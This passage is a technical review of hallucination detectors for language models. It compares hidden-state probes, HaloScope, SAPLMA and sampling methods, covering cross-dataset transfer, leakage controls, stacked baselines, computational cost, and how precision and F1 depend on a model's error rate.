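Many of the combinations are uninformative, because in this experiment the probe often failed even on the dataset it was trained on. It scored 0.40 on MedHallu, 0.44 on RAGTruth and 0.48 on the legal questions, so there was nothing useful to transfer. The probes trained on HaluBench, HaluEval and TruthfulQA are a better test, since they scored 0.80, 0.64 and 0.60 on their own datasets. They scored between 0.48 and 0.73 on the other datasets.

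The probe transferred best from HaluEval to HaluBench, scoring 0.725, but scored only 0.56 in the other direction. The paper attributes the higher score to the two datasets being of the same type, although elsewhere it groups HaluEval with the supplied-answer datasets and HaluBench with the freely generated ones. The overlap between the two datasets is a simpler explanation.

Some scores were far below 0.5. The probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it ranked correct answers as riskier than hallucinated ones more than two thirds of the time. In a new setting, a probe like this can be worse than no probe, because it directs warnings towards the better answers.

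Detectors can transfer better when their training data offer fewer shortcuts. Chen and colleagues trained their sparse-feature detector, HalluSAE, on 1,800 HaluEval examples balanced for answer length, question difficulty and type of error. Half involved numbers and half named entities. The detector kept an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA. Balancing length stops a detector from relying on answer length, though ChatGPT's style may still differ from HotpotQA's in other ways.

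### The conflicting results for HaloScope

HaloScope, which trains on unlabelled answers, did well in the PCNET study, where Nielsen and colleagues report averages of 0.67 to 0.87 for their four small models. It did poorly in the 22-method comparison, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.48 to 0.51 on five datasets and 0.67 on the sixth.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of data. TruthfulQA is the only dataset the two studies share, and their scores on it are roughly the same. Both scores are well below those in the original paper by Du and colleagues.

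| | Original study | PCNET study | 22-method comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model sizes (billions of parameters) | 6.7 and 7 | 1 to 8 | 70 |
| Author of the answers | the tested model | apparently the dataset | the dataset or other models |
| Source of the labels | similarity to a reference | apparently supplied with the answers | supplied with the answers |
| AUROC on TruthfulQA | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.51 |
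| AUROC on other datasets | 0.72 to 0.94 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.48 to 0.67 |

The high PCNET averages come from CoQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA. At least on TriviaQA, the mismatched wrong answers described earlier may cause much of the hidden-state variation that HaloScope is designed to find. A plausible misconception in TruthfulQA would stand out less.

The data cannot fully explain HaloScope's score of 0.50 here, because other studies got much higher scores with it on HaluEval. Chen and colleagues measured 0.84 with Gemma-2-9B, and Ettori and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.86 with three Llama models. Those studies used other models and prepared the data differently, but a chance-level score on a dataset with such strong text cues is a reason to check the implementation.

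Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as scoring the reconstruction error from a truncated singular value decomposition. The original method scores almost the opposite quantity. If $f$ is an answer's centred hidden state and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the main directions of variation, then

$$\lVert f\rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(f\cdot v_j)^2 + \text{reconstruction error}$$

where the error is squared. HaloScope gives a high score to an answer with a large component along the main directions, while reconstruction error measures what those directions leave out. For two answers at the same distance from the centre, more of one means less of the other. With one main direction along the horizontal axis, (4,0) has a squared component of 16 and an error of 0, and (0,4) has the reverse.

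The reconstruction-error description also leaves out the neural network that HaloScope trains on its provisional labels. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention a rerun with corrected official code, so the error may be only in the description and not in the experiment. They may also have chosen different settings from Nielsen and colleagues, such as the layer and the cutoff. Numerical precision is an unlikely explanation, since both studies compressed the models to 4 bits.

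Running both the original HaloScope code and the reconstruction-error version on the same set of model-written answers would show how much the implementation matters.

### Controls for a sound test

The most important control is to have the model under test write the answers. A researcher can keep the questions from a dataset such as HaluEval and discard its answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 17 datasets and 16 detectors, including HaloScope. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the scores exclude abstentions. Detector performance still varied with the task and the model, so even with this control, a test on one dataset supports only a narrow claim. For summaries and answers based on documents, *LUMINA* (2025) uses an extended RAGTruth test set with annotated responses from Llama-3-8B, which allows testing on a small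 model's own natural errors.

Using the model's own answers removes the difference in authorship, but wrong answers may still be longer or more common on certain topics. A text-only baseline can measure this. It should be a classifier trained on the words and length of the same labelled answers as the probe, with the same split and no access to the reference. A second baseline should use only the question and task type, which would expose shortcuts like the one in RAGTruth's business descriptions.

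Permuted labels are used to test for leakage. The researcher shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it on the true labels. If the AUROC is still well above 0.5, information about the test labels is leaking through the procedure. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead shuffled the test labels after training. This gives an average AUROC of 0.5 for any fixed set of scores, so their results of about 0.50 cannot be used to check for leakage. Neither kind of shuffling detects wording cues, because both also break the link between wording and label. One of their methods scored 1.00 on MedHallu and 0.50 with shuffled labels, and they still classed it as an artifact.

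The number of shuffles also limits what the test can show. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $m$ of them score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

With 30 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03. Testing 22 methods on six datasets gives up to 132 results, of which about four would reach that p-value by chance.

All answers to the same question should stay on one side of the training split. The final test should use a dataset that wasn't used to train the probe, choose a layer or set the cutoff. Its content must also be independent of the data used for those steps. HaluBench is a poor choice for testing a probe trained on HaluEval, because most of its examples come from HaluEval.

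## What hidden states add to cheaper signals

Even a clean test on a model's own answers measures only how well a detector works alone. Some of the information a probe finds in the hidden states may also be available from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or its agreement with other samples. Anyone who already collects those signals needs to know how much adding hidden states improves detection.

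A probe's standalone score doesn't show whether it adds anything to the output-side scores. In the made-up example below, the output-side scores, probe A and probe B each have an AUROC of 0.75. Adding A's scores to the output-side scores changes nothing, because A ranks the answers in the same order. Adding B's scores instead separates the answers perfectly, because B misranks a different pair.

| Answer | Output-side | Probe A | Probe B | Output-side + A | Output-side + B |
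| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The added value of hidden states is therefore a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

where $S^*$ is the best available combination of output-side signals and $H$ is the hidden-state probe.

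### A test against a combined baseline

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this difference for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that does not exist. A real identifier that belongs to a different weakness passes, so the task tests for fabrication, not correctness. The second task is multiple choice and is graded against an answer key.

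The baseline combines five blocks of information:

- the answer itself (the identifiers, or the chosen letter)
- its surface form, such as length and format
- its text, which in multiple choice means the text of the chosen option
- generation signals, meaning token probabilities, entropy and agreement among six answers to the same prompt
- the prompt

The hidden-state probe uses the layer 70% of the way up each model. It averages the hidden states over the identifier's tokens in the recall task and uses the hidden state at the answer letter in the multiple-choice task.

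Li, Ma and Wang combine the blocks by two-level stacking:

1. Divide the prompts into five folds and keep all answers to a prompt in the same fold.
2. On four of the folds, train a separate logistic regression for each block. Split these folds again into three parts, so that every training answer gets a score from a classifier that has not seen it.
3. Train a second logistic regression on those scores. The baseline version receives five scores per answer, and the fused version receives the same five plus the probe's.
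4. Apply everything to the fifth fold, and rotate until each fold has served as the test set.

The second-level score is

$$b + \sum_{k=1}^{5} a_k s_k + a_H s_H$$

with the last term present only in the fused version. The inner split in step 2 matters because a text classifier with tens of thousands of features can nearly memorise its training answers. Its scores on those answers would look far more reliable than they are, and the second level would trust them too much.

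A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between the two AUROCs. It draws prompts at random with replacement, takes all the answers to each drawn prompt, and computes both AUROCs on the same sample. After 20,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Pairing helps because an easy sample raises both scores. If one sample gives 0.80 and 0.83 and another gives 0.84 and 0.87, both scores rise by 0.04 but the difference stays at 0.03. The bootstrap does not retrain the classifiers, so the intervals leave out the variation that a new training set would cause.

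| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Added value (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
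| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

All the gains are positive, but the probes' standalone scores don't predict the size of the gains well. Those scores are much higher on recall, where the probes add almost nothing.

The original baseline contained only the text of the chosen option. The last row shows the results when the baseline also includes the model's full response. Llama writes an explanation with a median length of 886 characters, and including it removed about a third of the hidden states' apparent contribution. Qwen usually answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and its gain only fell from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

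A weak baseline can make hidden states look much more useful even when the resulting detector is worse, so reporting only the gain can mislead. Without the generation signals, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.5684 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.2567, nearly nine times the original. The fused detector's score fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251.

Stacking can also weaken the baseline. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation signals alone scored 0.8256, slightly above the combined baseline, probably because the other four blocks scored close to chance and added noise. Hidden states add 0.029 over the combined baseline but only 0.023 over the generation signals alone. Li, Ma and Wang had decided in advance to accept a baseline up to 0.02 below its best block. Only Llama's multiple-choice gains have intervals entirely above that margin.

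### Why recall left so little room

Qwen's recall baseline was already 0.9889, so a perfect detector could have added only 0.0111. Most of that baseline came from the identifier's text, since a classifier using only that text scored 0.9826.

This result is less surprising given that the classifier could simply learn which identifiers were fake. An identifier's status is the same wherever it appears, and the same identifiers kept recurring. Li, Ma and Wang split the data so that no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, but identifiers could appear in both. They also tried to separate the identifiers, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the answers into a single group, which made a useful split impossible.

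A better probe still added little to the cheaper signals. Turning each identifier into a standalone statement about its existence, and training the probe on the hidden states of those statements, raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.9438 to 0.9780 but its added value only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

Another of their tests suggests the gain would be larger on less familiar identifiers. They divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time, redefining the labels and hidden states to match. The baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285, about the same as in multiple choice. The redefined task is not strictly comparable to the original, and the baseline may have trailed its best block by slightly more than the permitted 0.02. Still, the gain of 0.0016 probably reflects how nearly solved the original task was more than how much hidden states add in general.

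The study is narrow in other ways. It covers one subject and two models of similar size, both compressed to 8 bits, and one rule for choosing the layer. A different layer might add more. A stronger baseline might leave less to add, since this one represents text by weighted word and character counts and does not include semantic entropy. *HALT* (2026) describes another candidate, a small recurrent network that learns from the sequence of token log-probabilities in an answer and needs no hidden states. (It has no connection with the question probe, whose first version had the same name.)

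Output-side signals can also be weak. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B judged their own long answers with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68. The value that hidden states add has to be measured separately for each task.

### When repeated sampling costs too much

These small gains were measured against a baseline that used six answers to every prompt, and a phone may have time to generate only one. A probe that adds 0.03 to that baseline may add much more to one that uses a single answer.

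Li, Fang and colleagues timed the detectors in *OpenHalDet* on Llama-3.2-3B with a data-centre GPU. The times below are for 100 examples, averaged over four datasets, and exclude the time taken to generate the original answer. The AUROC values come from the full benchmark, where the model wrote its own answers. Self-evaluation means asking the model whether its answer is true.

| Detector | Extra outputs per question | Seconds per 100 examples | AUROC, question answering | AUROC, mathematics |
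| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.712 | 0.666 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 173.9 | 0.685 | 0.758 |
| EigenScore | 5 | 433.7 | 0.645 | 0.665 |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 435.3 | 0.710 | 0.688 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 5 | 435.3 | 0.697 | 0.730 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions) | 5 | 441.1 | 0.698 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT (similarity) | 5 | 444.0 | 0.712 | 0.675 |

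Generating five extra answers took about 4.4 seconds per question, or 0.87 seconds each. If the original answer takes equally long, SAPLMA adds about 5% to the time, while repeated sampling makes it six times as long. The extra sampling time brings little benefit here. On mathematics, the version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions performs about as well as SAPLMA (0.766 against 0.765), and the other sampling methods do worse. On question answering, all the sampling methods do worse than SAPLMA.

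Two figures in the timing study could mislead. The 5.1 seconds listed for SAR, a sampling method, presumably excludes the time needed to generate its five extra answers. The study also reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for SAPLMA, well below the 0.77 for perplexity. The full benchmark is a better guide to accuracy, because the timing runs used at most 100 examples per dataset, about 60 of them for training, and a probe with thousands of weights cannot learn much from 60 answers.

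On that benchmark, SAPLMA scores about 5 points higher than perplexity on question answering and 10 points higher on mathematics. A detector that combined the two could give perplexity no weight, so with enough training data, adding hidden states to perplexity should improve detection by at least roughly those margins. However, SAPLMA learns from labelled answers and perplexity does not, so a trained detector based on token probabilities, such as *HALT*, would be a fairer comparison.

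The experiment by Li, Ma and Wang doesn't quite settle this question. When they removed the generation signals, they dropped both the token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, and the agreement between samples, which takes much more. The gain of 0.2567 is therefore too high an estimate for someone who can generate only one answer, and the gain of 0.0289 may be too low. The experiment still needed would keep the token probabilities and remove only the extra samples.

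Access to hidden states also does not guarantee a better detector. For Llama-3.2-3B, methods that use internal states had an average AUROC of 0.659 over all of OpenHalDet's datasets, compared with 0.665 for methods that use probabilities and 0.661 for those that use only text. The internal-state methods ranged from 0.567 to 0.755. The evidence for using hidden states comes from a few good detectors, most of them trained probes.

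Some hidden-state methods also require a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues report that HalluSAE, their sparse-feature detector, takes 2.3 times as much computation as a plain run of the model, compared with 1.1 times for perplexity and 7.2 times for probing every layer. They give a range of 5 to 10 times for SelfCheckGPT, so probing every layer takes a similar amount.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed their methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, after a shared step that extracts the hidden states. Features based on token probabilities took 2.1 milliseconds per prompt, SAPLMA took 111, and the layer-difference probe took 1,191 and needed 4.2 GB of memory. The layer-difference probe was no more accurate than SAPLMA overall, despite taking longer. Most of SAPLMA's 111 milliseconds must be overhead, because multiplying 8,192 numbers by 8,192 weights takes far less than a millisecond.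 In OpenHalDet the same step took 0.76 milliseconds on the smaller model.

### Precision depends on how often the model is wrong

AUROC compares wrong answers with correct ones and takes no account of how many there are of each. Someone who receives the warnings notices the numbers immediately. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is wrong, and the detector has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of the correct answers, then

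$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones, its precision (the share of its warnings that are right) still depends on how often the model is wrong. When 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so its precision is 30%. When 30% are wrong, the same detector flags 240 of the 300 wrong answers and 70 of the 700 correct ones, and its precision rises to 77%.

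| Share of answers that are wrong | Precision of the warnings | Wrong, of the answers not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 18% (Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice above) | 64% | 5% |
| 30% | 77% | 9% |
| 81% (Mistral-7B in *HalluLens*) | 97% | 49% |

Small models usually make more errors than large ones, so a detector of the same quality has higher precision on them. If 81% of answers are wrong, even flagging answers at random gives 81% precision. The last column matters more for a weak model, because an answer without a warning is still wrong about half the time. With a strong model, the problem is that most warnings are false and people may learn to ignore them.

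Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the threshold used in practice. Suppose one detector scores half of the wrong answers above all other answers and ranks the rest at random, while another scores half of the correct answers below all other answers and ranks the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first can catch half of the errors with no false alarms, while the second has to flag a quarter of the correct answers to do so. However, the second is better for deciding which answers can safely skip a check.

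The error rate also distorts a probe's probabilities. Researchers often train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as Nielsen and colleagues did with PCNET. If the error rate in use is $\pi$ and nothing else has changed, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives an answer an 80% chance of being wrong, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of answers are wrong in actual use, those odds have to be multiplied by 1/19, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. The odds become 4 to 19, and the corrected probability is 17%. A cutoff tuned on balanced data will have the same problem, because it was also chosen as if half of all answers were wrong.

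### The F1 score of a detector that flags everything

F1 has a floor, which is the score of a detector that simply flags every answer. In the earlier *HalluLens* example it was 0.90. For an error rate of $\pi$ it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A detector that flags every output as hallucinated has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test. In the PCNET study by Nielsen and colleagues, 31 of the 64 baseline F1 values (four baselines on four models and four datasets) are also 0.67, including 15 of the 16 on TruthfulQA.

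The likely cause is the choice of threshold. Nielsen and colleagues set PCNET's threshold to maximise F1. If they did the same for the baselines, any score with little information would flag nearly every answer. One baseline, a probe that predicts semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.33 on CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B, well below chance, but its F1 was still 0.67. PCNET's own F1 of 0.69 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-1B is therefore less impressive when compared with the F1 from flagging every answer.

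The F1 floor, which is the score from flagging every answer, also differs between datasets. Half of the answers in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's HaluBench sample and 31% of those in their RAGTruth sample were hallucinated, so the floors are 0.67 and 0.47. An F1 of 0.60 would be worse than flagging everything on HaluBench but better on RAGTruth.

### Comparing one model with another

Two models will get different questions wrong, so a comparison between them can only hold the procedure fixed. Both models should get the same questions, instructions, length limit and sampling settings, and the same judge should label their answers. Both probes should train on the same number of labelled answers, and the questions should be split into training and test sets the same way for both.

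Layer 20 of a 28-layer model has no exact counterpart in a 32-layer one, so the rule for choosing the layer should be the same for both models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose layers at the same fractions of depth in all twelve of their models before seeing results. Searching every layer is also fair if the search uses validation data and is the same for both models. The probe's regularization penalty should also be chosen by the same rule for both, because wider hidden states make overfitting easier.

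It would be unsafe to conclude from the multiple-choice results that Llama's hidden states hold more extra information than Qwen's. Li, Ma and Wang allowed Llama 512 tokens per answer and Qwen 16, and used different software versions to extract the chosen letter. They also did not rerun the analysis on only the 1,737 usable questions that the two models had in common.

Li, Fang and colleagues control their comparison more tightly by giving all detectors in OpenHalDet the same answers, labels, data splits and extra samples for each model. However, they use the test set to decide whether a high score means "wrong" or "right". This inflates the results of weak detectors, so one that only guesses will tend to land slightly above 0.5. Making this choice on training data would avoid the bias when comparing models.

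Small test sets can hide a real difference. OpenHalDet's TruthfulQA test set for Llama-3.2-3B has 154 answers, and SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.82. For the 33 programming problems from HumanEval, the interval is 0.56 to 0.94. A paired bootstrap over questions can reduce the uncertainty about a difference between two models. Each draw should sample questions, include both models' answers to each one, and recompute both AUROCs.
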